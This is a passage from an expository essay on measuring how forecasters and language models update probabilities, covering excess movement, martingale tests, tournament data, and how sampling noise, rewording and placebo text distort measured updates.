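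Excess movement can thus expose bad calibration. Claude Sonnet 5 gave forecasts of about 5% for events that happened 38% of the time. If the next step revealed the outcome, these forecasts would have an excess of roughly 0.30, about six times the movement expected from a calibrated 5% forecast. An underconfident forecaster has negative excess. For example, forecasting 70% for events that happen 90% of the time gives 0.4 × (−0.2), or −0.08.

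Of the three imaginary forecasters from earlier, Ana (who always says 50%) and Ben (who says 80% or 20%) have zero excess movement because both are well calibrated. Cleo, who says 100% or 0% and is wrong one time in five, has an excess of 0.20. Excess movement doesn't distinguish Ben from Ana, even though Ben knows far more.

### What faulty updating does

A forecaster who starts with correct beliefs can also update them wrongly. Augenblick and Rabin describe four common faults by changing the weights in Bayes' rule. A rational forecaster multiplies the old odds by the strength of the evidence. A biased one first raises either the old odds or the strength of the evidence to a power, which gives it too much weight if the power is above 1 and too little if the power is below 1.

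In their example, the forecaster starts with a correct prior of 20% and gets a signal that is right 80% of the time. The last column comes from applying the formula to their numbers.

| Fault | After a "no" signal | After a "yes" signal | Expected excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 50% | 0 |
| Old belief counts too little (power ½) | 11% | 67% | 0.053 |
| Old belief counts too much (power 2) | 2% | 20% | −0.075 |
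| Evidence counts too much (power 2) | 2% | 80% | 0.040 |
| Evidence counts too little (power ½) | 11% | 33% | −0.011 |

Psychologists call the fault in the second row base-rate neglect. The third row shows entrenchment, which Augenblick and Rabin treat as a form of confirmation bias. The last two rows show overreaction and underreaction.

In both entrenchment and underreaction, the old belief wins out over the new evidence, but an entrenched forecaster ends up too certain, while an underreacting one ends up not certain enough. Augenblick and Rabin can tell all four faults apart only by comparing movement and uncertainty reduction, each separately, with what a rational forecaster would have shown given the same signals. Outside a laboratory, people usually don't know how a rational forecaster would have responded.

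Excess movement is best understood as a tendency for beliefs to drift back towards 50%. Base-rate neglect and overreaction both pull the average next belief towards 50%, as does an overconfident initial belief once evidence corrects it. Entrenchment pushes beliefs away from 50%. The Martingale Score, the slope in a regression of belief changes on prior beliefs, also measures this push.

The size of the excess is also hard to interpret without knowing its cause. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who received twenty signals, each right 75% of the time, and then learned the truth. When the forecasters exaggerated the evidence with a power of 1.25, movement was 27% above the benchmark. When they gave too little weight to their old beliefs, with a power of 0.75, it was 144% above. These forecasters moved more because they forgot a little at every step and had to learn the same things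 again.

This kind of forgetting doesn't have to hurt calibration. Someone who remembers only the latest signal but interprets it correctly is perfectly calibrated, yet their beliefs still move far too much. The beliefs of a language model that sees only the newest search results at each date would also move too much, even if it interpreted every result correctly.

### What the tournament forecasters did

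Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to the Good Judgment Project's data from 2011 to 2014, which included 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people on 291 events. Most people did not return to enter 0% or 100% after a question had closed, so the researchers added the outcome to the end of each stream. They found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction overall, and movement exceeded uncertainty reduction for about 64% of the forecasters. Random errors in the numbers people entered could inflate the excess, but explaining all of it would take errors with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points around a forecast of 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible.

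People who moved their beliefs too much also tended to keep doing so. A person's excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.23 with their excess in the second half, but many people made too few forecasts for their individual figures to be reliable. Among people who made more forecasts than average, the correlation was 0.71. This is slightly below the 0.79 for update magnitude in Atanasov and colleagues' sample, but high enough to treat excess movement as a trait.

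In an appendix, Atanasov and colleagues compared their own groups of forecasters with the benchmark, where zero is ideal:

| Group | Average excess movement per question |
|---|---|
| Small updates | 0.006 |
| Large updates | 0.074 |
| Frequent updates | 0.024 |
| Infrequent updates | 0.044 |

People who made small updates came closest to the benchmark, and their slight excess over it could be due to chance. People who made large updates were furthest from it. How often people updated mattered much less than how large their updates were.

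This supports the idea that small updates were a sign of good forecasting and not just of caution, since cautious people who ignored the news would not have been more accurate. But part of the pattern is automatic, because excess movement contains the squares of the same steps that make up update magnitude. People who take larger steps from the same starting forecast will therefore have more of it. The appendix also compares movement with all of the uncertainty in the first forecast, which is correct only if each stream ends with the outcome, and it doesn't mention adding the outcomes. If Atanasov and colleagues left them out, the true excess was higher in every group, including the one that seems nearly perfect.

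The figures also don't show that people who made large updates overreacted to news. Their first forecasts were worse and they were less well calibrated, so overconfidence in those forecasts could explain much of their excess movement.

### How updates can be too small when movement is too large

The excess movement seems to contradict the simulation in which 65% of forecasters would have scored better with larger updates. If people moved too much, it is unclear why moving further would have helped them.

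A bad starting forecast can produce both results. In the earlier example, a forecaster puts ten events at 90%, and seven happen. Suppose the forecaster responds to some news by going up to 95% on those seven and down to 40% on the other three. These updates all go in the right direction but not far enough. Once the outcomes are known, the average movement is 0.127, about 40% more than the 0.09 that a 90% start allows. If every update were 30% larger, the forecasts would become 96.5% and 25%. The average Brier score of the last forecasts (on the 0-to-1 scale) would improve from 0.050 to 0.020, but the average movement would rise to 0.149. The forecaster's underlying mistake was to start at 90%, and correcting it properly requires a lot of movement.

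Timing is another possible explanation, because the simulation scored only each person's last forecast, whereas excess movement adds up over the whole stream. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people a task with two equally likely possibilities and signals of 16 strengths. People moved too far on signals that were right less than 60% of the time and not far enough on signals that were right more than two thirds of the time, with the crossover at about 64%. According to the researchers' fitted curve, people would treat a signal that is right 52% of the time as if it were right about 53% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time as if it were right only 83%.

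The error on the weak signal is small, but a forecaster who follows a question for months may see many weak signals. Augenblick and colleagues found the matching pattern in more than 5 million sports bets and in 4 million daily prices of S&P 500 options, from which they inferred the market's beliefs. Long before the result, when each day's news was less informative, market beliefs moved more than the uncertainty fell. Close to the result, when the news was more informative, beliefs moved less than the uncertainty fell. In the options data, the early excess was larger than the later shortfall, so beliefs still moved too much overall.

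If tournament forecasters behaved the same way, they would have moved too much overall while moving too little in response to the late, decisive news that shaped their last forecasts. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on the tournament data, and market prices combine many people's views and appetites for risk. Either way, the contradiction is small, because enlarging everybody's updates improved the last forecasts by only 0.3%.

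The same cancelling can hide errors. After Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades, the movement in beliefs implied by in-play bets on the Betfair exchange was within about 1% of the benchmark. But they note that beliefs can move too much early and too little later while the total movement stays close to the benchmark.

### Why a long drift in one direction can be rational

A forecaster whose probability falls week after week looks slow to accept the obvious. If the probability was always going to end up near zero, it seems the forecaster should have moved it there straight away.

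Suppose the question of whether Assad will fall has ten months to run, and the correct probability is 10%, spread evenly over the period. The chance that he falls in the first month is about 1%. If he does, the forecast jumps by 90 points. If he doesn't, nine months remain and the forecast should drop to about 9%. The drop is nearly certain but small, and the jump is rare but large, so the expected change is zero. A forecaster who went to 0% immediately would be wrong about one such question in ten.

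Most of the tournament's questions had a deadline and ended without change, so good forecasters should usually have gradually lowered their probabilities of change on them. A test for sluggishness that uses only these questions will make even good forecasters look sluggish, because the upward jumps that balance the gradual declines are all in the questions that ended in change.

Augenblick and Rabin use a similar example to show how little a rational forecaster's beliefs might move. A politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first, and the risk of a gaffe is the same small amount each day. Suppose the election is 50 days away and his chance of winning is 50%. If he avoids a gaffe, the forecast rises by about a point a day until it reaches 100%. The total movement is then about 0.005, compared with an expected 0.25. A perfect forecaster will show this little movement half the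 time, even though it looks like severe underreaction. In the other half, the forecast drops to zero from somewhere between 50% and 100%, which brings the average movement up to 0.25.

Regular reversals can also be rational. Augenblick and Rabin imagine that the politician and his rival take turns to risk a gaffe, with a 25% chance of losing on each turn and a long time until the election. His chance of winning is 43% before his own turn, 57% if he gets through it, and 43% again if his rival gets through hers. As long as neither slips, a perfect forecaster will alternate between 43% and 57%. This is unlikely to last long, since they get through ten turns in total only about 6% of the time, but a few reversals in one stream are not evidence of bad updating.

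### Limits of the benchmark

A single stream of forecasts is strong evidence of irrationality only if its movement is extreme. Augenblick and Rabin show that, for a question that starts at 50%, a rational forecaster's total movement will exceed 2.07 no more than 5% of the time, and they think the true limit is closer to 1.31. Even 1.31 is equivalent to 131 changes of 10 points, when 25 would be normal. Low movement in a single stream is never suspicious, because the forecaster might be watching a politician who never slips.

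Many streams are therefore necessary. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their main test unless the total movement across all streams is at least 3. That takes about a dozen resolved questions starting at 50%, or about 34 starting at 10%. Even then, the test will often miss modest faults. In their simulations, it detected forecasters who exaggerated the evidence with a power of 1.2 10% of the time with ten streams and 62% of the time with a hundred. It detected entrenchment of the same strength 38% of the time with ten streams and nearly 100% of the time with a hundred.

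The test also cannot detect an error in a step that starts at exactly 50%, where 2p − 1 is zero. A forecaster who always moved from 50% to 75%, whatever the news, would violate the martingale property, but those moves would have no excess movement. Errors in steps that start close to 50% are nearly as hard to detect. When the simulated forecasters started at 60% and the right number was 50%, the test flagged 6% of the sets of a hundred streams, compared with about 5% when nothing is wrong. The test would therefore have very little power to detect errors in a language model that falls back to 50% whenever it is unsure.

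The benchmark also doesn't measure how much a forecaster knows. Someone who misses half the news but responds correctly to the other half will match the benchmark perfectly. So will someone who knows only how often such events happen in general and forecasts that rate until the outcome is known.

A researcher can run the test before the truth is known, because the theorem covers unfinished streams. The most serious problem with doing so is that, as Augenblick and Rabin point out, a forecaster who updates consistently on a completely mistaken view of the evidence will pass. They note that adding the final outcomes catches many of these errors. Atanasov and Himmelstein accordingly list the measure with those that require outcomes, rather than with update frequency and magnitude, which do not.

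Including the outcome as a final update can change the sign of excess movement, as the invented language model from earlier shows. Its answers to the Assad question went from 30% to 35%, with small changes in between. Before the outcome, its movement was only 0.008, but its uncertainty had risen slightly, so its excess movement was 0.026. After the outcome took the probability to zero, the excess was −0.079, even though the model had not made another forecast. A single stream of forecasts proves nothing in either case.

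## How do wording and sampling imitate a change of belief?

The invented language model answered the Assad question with 30, 34, 34, 31, 38 and 35%. These answers have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of 2.9 points. Some current models vary almost that much when they get an identical question six times with no news in between. The model may therefore have learned nothing in those six weeks, although the calculations so far have treated every change as a change of belief.

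A reading can change even when the model's belief has not. The model may answer the same prompt differently on another run, or its answer may change because someone has reworded the question or added text on any subject to the prompt. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025), which used models to estimate disagreement after European Central Bank press conferences, sets out a simple way to measure such effects. The researcher varies one thing, such as the run or the prompt, holds the rest fixed, and compares the resulting spread with the real differences between cases.

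### The same prompt, run again

Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and a different number. Developers can often reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature setting, but not every service allows this. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) points out that most providers either offer no way to fix the random choices or do not keep results identical when their infrastructure changes.

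For strong models the typical variation is small. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked four models six times whether each of 150 cancer drug trials would run to completion. For every model, the median standard deviation of a trial's six forecasts was about 2 points. Some trials varied far more, however. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave the same number all six times for 43% of the trials, but its forecasts jumped between 0 and 100% for 21% of them. The models may have been steadier than usual because they remembered many of these trials. Claude Opus 5.5 could give the exact registry number for 69% of the trials in the full set from a description alone.

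*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) found a similar figure with everyday questions. When gpt-6.1-sol answered the same prompt twice, its two probabilities differed by 2.3 points on average, which is what a standard deviation of 2 points would produce. Two much smaller models varied far more, with average differences of 7.7 points for OLMo-2 7B and 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B.

Studies often report consistency as a share of variance, which can make noise look negligible. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a model produce three forecasts from each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance came from differences between the responses. That is consistent enough for most purposes. But if a model's probabilities have a standard deviation of 25 points across questions and 4% of that variance is noise, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. That is more than the 4.5 points that Gemini 3.8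 Flash moved on average with full memory.

Answers vary more from run to run when each run does its own research. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system in which several copies of a model search the news and make forecasts separately. They found single runs unstable, partly because of randomness in the model and partly because a run might miss key information or rely on the wrong base rate. Averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140.

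We can estimate the noise from that improvement. Random error adds its variance to the expected Brier score, and averaging ten independent runs removes nine tenths of that variance. An improvement of 0.0042 therefore implies a variance of about 0.0047, or a standard deviation of about 7 points. This figure gives extra weight to the questions on which runs disagreed most, so it is consistent with a median of 2 points. Some of the variation is not strictly noise, because runs that found different articles had different evidence.

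### The same question, reworded

Models can be extremely sensitive to how a prompt is presented. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported that formatting alone, such as different spacing and separators, could change one Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Current models are less sensitive, but rewording a prompt can still affect their answers.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) rewrote an instruction for labelling texts in several ways meant to preserve its meaning. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by about 3 points, which could be due to chance. Results from the version with rearranged clauses differed from those of the other versions by 8 to 28 points.

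Evidence presented as a challenge has the same problem. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) measured how often three small models abandoned their answers under pressure, using twelve versions of the challenge written by two people. The standard deviation of this rate across versions was 8 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. Someone who used only one version could easily have mistaken the effect of that script for a general tendency to change answers.

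Neither study concerned probability forecasts. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 38 prompts on 100 forecasting questions with four models from 2024. The average forecast ranged only from 43 to 48% across prompts, but the prompts had more effect on how far forecasts were from 50%. The average distance was 12 points with a prompt that warned against anchoring and 20 points with one that asked for Bayesian reasoning, whose forecasts were also less accurate. Many of these prompts asked for a different method of thinking, so they were not paraphrases. Less is known about how much a pure paraphrase changes a current model's forecast than about how much a second run does.

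Some rewordings also change the emphasis without changing the facts. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) described identical odds in terms of gains or losses. The models' recommendations differed more between the two descriptions than between repeated runs of the same prompt. This remained true when the researchers rewrote the prompts in a conversational style.

Awkward wording barely affects a measurement of updating if it stays the same throughout and shifts every answer equally. If a prompt adds 6 points to every forecast, the difference between any two forecasts stays the same. Wording distorts the measurement when it changes between forecasts or when it affects how strongly the model responds to the news.

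### Adding irrelevant text

Experimenters usually test whether news has changed a model's belief by comparing its answers with and without the news in the prompt. Adding the news also makes the prompt longer and may suggest that something has happened that should affect the answer.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested how well a judge model marked errors in written answers, including answers that had none. Without a source document, the judge marked an average of 12.4 false errors per error-free answer. The correct source reduced this to 7.5, but an unrelated source of the same length raised it to 20.9, 69% more than with no source. The unrelated source also raised the share of real errors that the judge caught from 61% to 76%, because some of the extra marks happened to be right. Anyone who looked only at the errors caught would have concluded that the judge had learned something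 from the unrelated source.

Smaller cues can also have an effect. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), irrelevant labels shifted the verdicts of most of the small open-weight judges towards the side the label favoured. A different prompt almost eliminated the effect. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), the average confidence of two judge models was 3.81 with no explanation of the case, 3.90 with a placebo explanation and 3.95 with a real one. The placebo therefore produced about two thirds of the increase, but the whole increase was so small that this split is weak evidence.

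Extra text does not always change a model's answers much. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) used a model to simulate 120 people answering a survey about trust in an institution. A placebo text changed their answers by less than 0.1 scale points compared with no text, at each of three temperatures. In the same study, however, a text meant to be mildly positive lowered trust. The text described a problem, uncertainty and a passive institution, so the model's response was arguably more sensible than the designers' label.

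None of these experiments measured forecasts, and their results range from no effect to a very large one. Experimenters therefore have no standard amount to subtract from an update to allow for the added text.

### Learning something and hearing someone say it

Jhang's study is the most direct test of how presentation changes the size of a model's updates. It paired short scene descriptions, taken from image captions, with statements that might be true of the scene. Each pair had two additional sentences, one that made the statement more likely and one that made it less likely. The model gave a probability for the statement with neither sentence, and then, in separate conversations, with each of them.

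The additional sentence came after either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang also compared asking the model for one probability with asking it for five, along with a weight for how plausible it thought each one was. The main tests covered 15 configurations, each a model paired with a way of running it, and 23,400 planned answers. Some configurations used all 240 pairs and the others used 120 of them.

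Jhang measured movement as half the gap between the probability after the strengthening sentence and the probability after the weakening one. If these are 80% and 30%, the movement is 25 points. The starting probability cancels out, and so does any effect that adding a sentence has equally on both probabilities.

With the "you learned" wording and a single probability, every configuration moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. Individual updates were less dependable, and even gpt-6.1-sol moved the wrong way 9% of the time. Some of these cases were probably mistakes in the data, since people who checked the original sentences thought that about 9% of the weakening ones strengthened the statement.

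The "someone said" wording reduced movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. The table shows eight of the 15, including the two exceptions, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5 4B. The percentages are calculated from Jhang's results.

| Model | Movement, "you learned" | Movement, "someone said" | Share lost | Change when giving five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 21% | −2.5 |
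| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 14% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 24.2 | 14% | −3.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 20.0 | 31% | −5.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 16.7 | 5% | −2.3 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 24% | −13.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.4 | 12.3 | 37% | −13.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 18.7 | 19.4 | none | −5.2 |

Across the 13 configurations, 11% to 37% of the movement depended on whether the model had "learned" the sentence or someone had said it.

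Much of this loss may be reasonable, because a remark by an unnamed person is weaker evidence than a fact. Suppose that learning for certain that a sentence is true should raise a probability from 50 to 75%. If someone merely says the sentence, and there is an 80% chance that they know and a 20% chance that the remark is worthless, the probability should rise to 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50, or 70%. The update is then 20 points instead of 25, a loss of 20%. On this simple account, the models' losses of 11 to 37% correspond to a 63 to 89% chance that the speaker knows, which isn't unreasonable.

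But a simple discount does not seem to explain the details. If a model treated unnamed speakers as 80% reliable, its responses to strengthening and weakening sentences should both shrink by about a fifth. gpt-6.1-sol's average response fell by 10% for strengthening sentences and 33% for weakening ones. OLMo-2's response fell by about two thirds for strengthening sentences and did not fall for weakening ones. Jhang noticed these differences only after seeing the results and did not test them separately, so they may not recur.

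A discount should also never reverse an update, yet wrong-way updates became more common with "someone said" in all seven configurations for which Jhang compares the rates. They rose from 9% to 12% for gpt-6.1-sol and from 16% to 22% for OLMo-2. Random variation could explain part of the rise, because noise can more easily outweigh a smaller real update, but it is a poor explanation for the most dramatic case. One caption described two college football players in a game, and the weakening sentence said that the players were all 10 years old. A version of Gemma 4 went from 80% to 0% when it "learned" this, but from 80% to 100% when "someone said" it. Dismissing the remark as absurd would justify staying at 80%, but it's hard to see why the remark should make the model more certain.

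### One estimate or five

In the last column of the table, only the answer format changed. The situation and evidence were the same, but the model gave five weighted estimates instead of one, and Jhang used their weighted average. Doubts about anyone's reliability therefore can't explain any change in the result.

This made extreme answers (5% or less, or 95% or more) rarer in all 15 configurations. Their share fell from 25% to 14% for gpt-6.1-sol and from 42% to 5% for OLMo-2. OLMo-2 also lost 68% of its movement, so its drop in extreme answers isn't necessarily an improvement. For that model, the format mattered nearly three times as much as the difference between a fact and a rumour. For gpt-6.1-sol it mattered about half as much, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5 it made no clear difference.

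We cannot tell which format gives the better measurement, because the data record whether each sentence should raise or lower the probability, but not by how much. A single estimate can also hide an update, because a model that starts at 100% cannot go higher.

The measured movement also depends on how the five numbers are combined. For Gemma 4 31B, the weighted average moved 2.9 points less than a single estimate did. A plain average of the same five numbers moved 7.0 points less, while the estimate with the highest weight moved 0.6 points more. In a smaller test with 30 pairs, GPT-4o mini's movement fell by half when Jhang requested the five weighted estimates as bare data instead of ordinary lines of text, while GPT-4.1 mini's movement hardly changed.

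### What random noise does to each measure

Suppose a model's belief about Assad stays at exactly 30%, but each reading contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two readings contains both errors, so its variance is 25 + 25 = 50 and its standard deviation is about 7.1 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average size of the difference, ignoring direction, is 0.80 times that, so the model appears to move about 5.6 points on average even though its belief hasn't changed.

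Movement, the sum of squared changes, grows by the same variance at every step, which is 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, on the 0-to-1 scale. Thirty steps add 0.15. The last reading is as noisy as the first, so the average uncertainty does not fall and all of the 0.15 is excess movement. By comparison, a rational forecaster starting at 30% should move only 0.21 in total by the time the question resolves.

The result also holds when the belief changes. The excess movement of a single step is (2p − 1)(p − p′). If the present reading p is the true belief plus an error e, then e appears in both brackets, and the product contains the term 2e². This term averages 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise, and the other terms containing errors average zero. Augenblick and Rabin derive this bias of 2σ² per step.

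Noise also biases the regression of belief changes on the beliefs before them. An error that makes the present reading too high makes the next change too low by the same amount, since the next reading does not repeat the error. This contributes −σ² to the covariance between the two. Dividing by the variance of the readings gives the false slope:

false slope = −σ² / variance of the readings

The false slope is therefore the fraction of the variance in the readings that comes from noise, with a minus sign. If the readings vary only because of noise, as they do for the single question with a fixed belief, the slope is −1. If the readings come from many questions and have a standard deviation of 25 points, their variance is 625. Noise contributes 25 of that, so the slope is −25/625, or −0.04.

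The next table applies these formulas to three levels of noise, assuming 31 readings and no change of belief. The first and last columns correspond to the noise that Jhang found in gpt-6.1-sol and Qwen3-8B.

| Measure | Noise of 2 points | Noise of 5 points | Noise of 8.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent size of each update | 2.3 points | 5.6 points | 9.6 points |
| Different forecasts, rounded to whole points | 27 | 29 | 30 |
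| Excess movement | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| False slope (readings with a spread of 25 points) | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

All three of these models look very good by the tournament's standards. A model with 5 points of noise ignores every piece of news, but it updates more often and in smaller steps than the superforecasters did. It makes 29 forecasts per question and moves by less than 6 points per update, while the superforecasters averaged 5.1 forecasts and 11 points.

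The martingale tests mislead in the opposite direction. They detect a problem, but overreaction also produces positive excess movement and a negative slope. The same stream can therefore look like careful forecasting on one set of measures and overreaction on another.

Noise can also hide entrenchment, the tendency of a model to drift further in the direction it already favours. If the true slope is 0.03, with 5 points of noise and a spread of 25 points between readings, the measured slope is about −0.01, so the model appears to overreact very slightly. Independent noise cannot make a rational model look entrenched.

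Reversals would help identify noise. When readings vary independently around a fixed belief, each update reverses the direction of the previous one two thirds of the time, because the second of any three consecutive readings has a two-thirds chance of being the highest or the lowest.

This all assumes that each error is independent of the last. If the model sees its last forecast and starts from it, the error can carry over. In the extreme case, each forecast equals the previous one plus a fresh random error, and the forecasts wander. After ten steps with errors of 5 points, the model will typically be 16 points from where it began, with no evidence for the change. Because the new errors average zero, the forecasts still satisfy the martingale property, so memory can make the model look more rational without removing the noise. Neither test would reveal the problem until the outcomes were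 known.

### Is noise a failing or a nuisance?

Augenblick and Rabin are not very concerned about small errors. In their simulations, noise with a standard deviation of about 5 points at a forecast of 50% raised movement by only 8%. Rounding forecasts to the nearest 5 points had an erratic effect, ranging from a 1% decrease in movement to a 5% increase.

Their 8% is much less than the calculation for the Assad question implies because the simulated forecasters received twenty fairly strong signals and soon became nearly certain. Errors have to shrink as a forecast approaches 0 or 100%. A model that stays near 30% for thirty readings has the full amount of noise in every reading, so the bias is worst for slow questions with frequent readings.

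Augenblick and Rabin think it may be better to treat very large errors as "a deviation to be detected rather than a nuisance to remove". Someone whose real opinion swings at random from day to day is not updating rationally, so a test that finds excess movement is correct.

Akke and colleagues take the opposite view. They study how a model responds to experimental results, and they object that measurement noise makes even a perfectly rational agent seem to overreact. They therefore corrected both the slope and the excess movement for noise before judging the models. This is the right approach for their study, because some of the noise came from the judge model that read the reasoning, and the judge's errors should not count as irrationality in the model under test.

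The case is less clear when the noise comes from the model's own answers. If a model without memory says 25% on one run and 35% on another, it has not changed its opinion, as a person who gave those answers on successive days would have. The average over many runs seems a better candidate for the model's belief than either number. But most people ask a model only once, so the answer they get includes the noise.

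It is reasonable to judge this noise by its effect on accuracy. Noise of 5 points adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, although it can increase the apparent movement on a slow question by more than half. Treating such noise as a sign of irrationality would exaggerate a small fault. DeepSeek's jumps between 0 and 100% matter much more. If a model gives each of those answers half the time, the noise alone adds 0.25 to its score, which equals the total score of a forecaster who always says 50%.

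## How can a belief update be measured apart from prompt sensitivity?

Suppose a researcher wants to know how far one news article moves a model on the Assad question. Asking once before the article and once after it won't settle this, because sampling noise alone can produce a difference of several points. A better experiment measures the other things that move the answer and then removes them:

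1. Fix the question, its deadline and the rule for deciding the outcome, and choose evidence with a reliable date.
2. Write about ten wordings of the question that mean the same thing.
3. Ask each wording several times without the evidence, in a new conversation each time.
4. Change only the stated date and ask again.
5. Keep the new date and add a placebo update, a text that resembles the real evidence in form but should not change the probability.
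6. Replace the placebo with the real evidence. If there are several pieces, vary their order.
7. Repeat step 6 with evidence that points the other way.
8. Estimate how much of the variation in the answers comes from the evidence, the wording and random sampling.

Parts of this procedure come from published studies. Jhang asked the before and after questions in separate conversations, paired evidence for each statement with evidence against it, and repeated some prompts to measure noise. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) used a placebo in a forecasting experiment, and *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) used two placebos in a medical experiment. The other steps are proposals: changing the date alone, reusing one set of wordings throughout, varying the order of the news, and estimating all three sources of variation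 together. They are ordinary experimental practice, but no published study of forecast updates seems to combine them.

The wordings can differ in vocabulary, sentence order and layout, but not in the deadline or the rule for deciding the outcome. Somebody who hasn't seen the results should check that the wordings are equivalent. It would also help to phrase half of them as the opposite question ("Will Assad still be president on 1 May 2020?") and subtract those answers from 100. This would cancel out the drift towards "yes" that some models show when a prompt contains more text, whatever the question.

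### How many readings are enough?

Suppose the effects of the ten wordings on the model's answer have a standard deviation of 6 points, and repeated answers to the same wording have a standard deviation of 5 points. The researcher uses each wording four times before the news and four times after it, which gives 40 answers before and 40 after.

If the researcher uses the same ten wordings both times, each wording's offset appears in both averages and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, leaving only the sampling noise. An average of 40 readings then has a variance of 25/40, or 0.625. The difference between two such averages has twice that variance, 1.25, so its standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) is the square root of 1.25, or about 1.1 points.

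If the ten wordings used after the news are different from the ten used before, the offsets no longer cancel. Each average then has a variance of 36/10 + 25/40, or 4.225, and the standard error of the difference is √8.45, about 2.9 points. Bringing the standard error back to 1.1 points would take about 68 wordings before the news and 68 different ones after.

This assumes that each wording's offset is stable. Some wordings may also make the model respond more strongly to the news, and that difference doesn't cancel. The last column of the table shows the case where the true update varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

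| Readings before and after | Standard error, stable offsets | Standard error, varying response |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, one run | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| One wording, 40 runs | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Ten wordings, four runs each, same ones reused | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Ten wordings, four runs each, new ones after the news | 2.9 | 3.1 |

The precision gained by asking one wording 40 times may apply only to that wording, even if it looks the same as the precision from asking ten wordings four times each. A safer standard error comes from calculating an update for each of the ten wordings and dividing the standard deviation of those updates by √10. This includes any differences in how strongly the model responds to each wording.

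A short pilot can show how many runs an experiment needs. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) asked four models which of two patients should get priority for treatment, then added a sentence about the patients' backgrounds. Estimating an average shift to within ε points with 95% confidence takes roughly (1.96 × s/ε)² runs, where s is the standard deviation of the shift between runs. In the paper's pilot, s was at most about 3 points, so 20 runs gave a margin of 1.4 points or less. In the Assad example, s is 7.1 points for a single wording, so a margin of 2 points takes 48 pairs of readings.

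### What the placebo and the date change

Here are some invented results for the Assad question, each an average of 40 readings with the same ten wordings. Every prompt mentions that Assad is still in office.

| Contents of the prompt | Average answer |
|---|---|
| 1 February, no news | 34% |
| 1 March, no news | 31% |
| 1 March, placebo article | 33% |
| 1 March, article about a rebel advance | 42% |
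| 1 March, article about a government victory | 27% |

In a simple before-and-after comparison, the answer rose 8 points with the rebel advance and fell 7 with the government victory, so the model looks even-handed. Those changes include the effects of the date, which lowered the answer by 3 points, and of the presence of an article, which raised it by 2. Compared with the placebo on the same date, which removes both effects, the rebel advance raised the answer by 9 points and the victory lowered it by 6. Compared with no news on 1 March, which removes only the effect of the date, the changes would have been 11 and 4 points, and the model would have looked almost three times as responsive to bad news for Assad as to good news.

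Subtracting the placebo does not make the updates less precise, because the original reading cancels out and the standard error of each update remains 1.1. The 3-point difference between 9 and 6 is less certain. It includes the placebo average twice, so its standard error is about 1.9 and the whole difference could be due to chance.

A later date should lower the model's forecast, because less time remains for the event to happen. This model may have lowered its forecast too little. If the risk to Assad were the same every month, a forecast of 34% with three months to go should have fallen to about 24% with two months to go. The researcher should therefore report the effect of the date separately from the effect of the news. Here, the news alone moved the forecast by 9 points, and the news and the date together moved it by 6.

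Yuan and colleagues changed the date and the news together, so on a question with a deadline their measured update combines the model's response to the news with its response to having less time left. When the news makes the event more likely, the news should raise the model's estimate and the shorter time should lower it, so a model that handled both correctly would look less responsive to news than it was.

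Lu and Zhang gave small models articles supporting "yes", articles supporting "no", or, as a placebo, balanced articles on the same topic, for 500 questions with known outcomes. The balanced articles raised the average forecast by 3 to 7 points, depending on the model and its instructions. In one version, five articles supporting "yes" raised forecasts by 21.5 points, while five supporting "no" lowered them by only 9.7. After subtracting the placebo's effect, the shifts were 17.9 and 13.3 points, so much of the apparent preference for "yes" came from adding articles of any kind.

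Subtracting the placebo's average effect doesn't correct the forecast for each question, however. In the same version, the placebo moved 30% of the forecasts that had been below 50% to above it, and 17% of the others to below it, although the average forecast rose by less than 4 points. Only 12% of forecasts crossed 50% when the model was run again without added articles. A placebo can therefore make answers more erratic as well as shift them, so researchers should report the average size of the change, ignoring direction, along with the average change.

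This also limits what Gibson and colleagues' placebos can establish. The placebos were an irrelevant case number, a sentence saying there was no additional clinical information, and an exact repeat of the scenario. None produced a significant average shift towards either patient. But since none favoured either patient, a model that moved at random in both directions would also have had an average shift close to zero.

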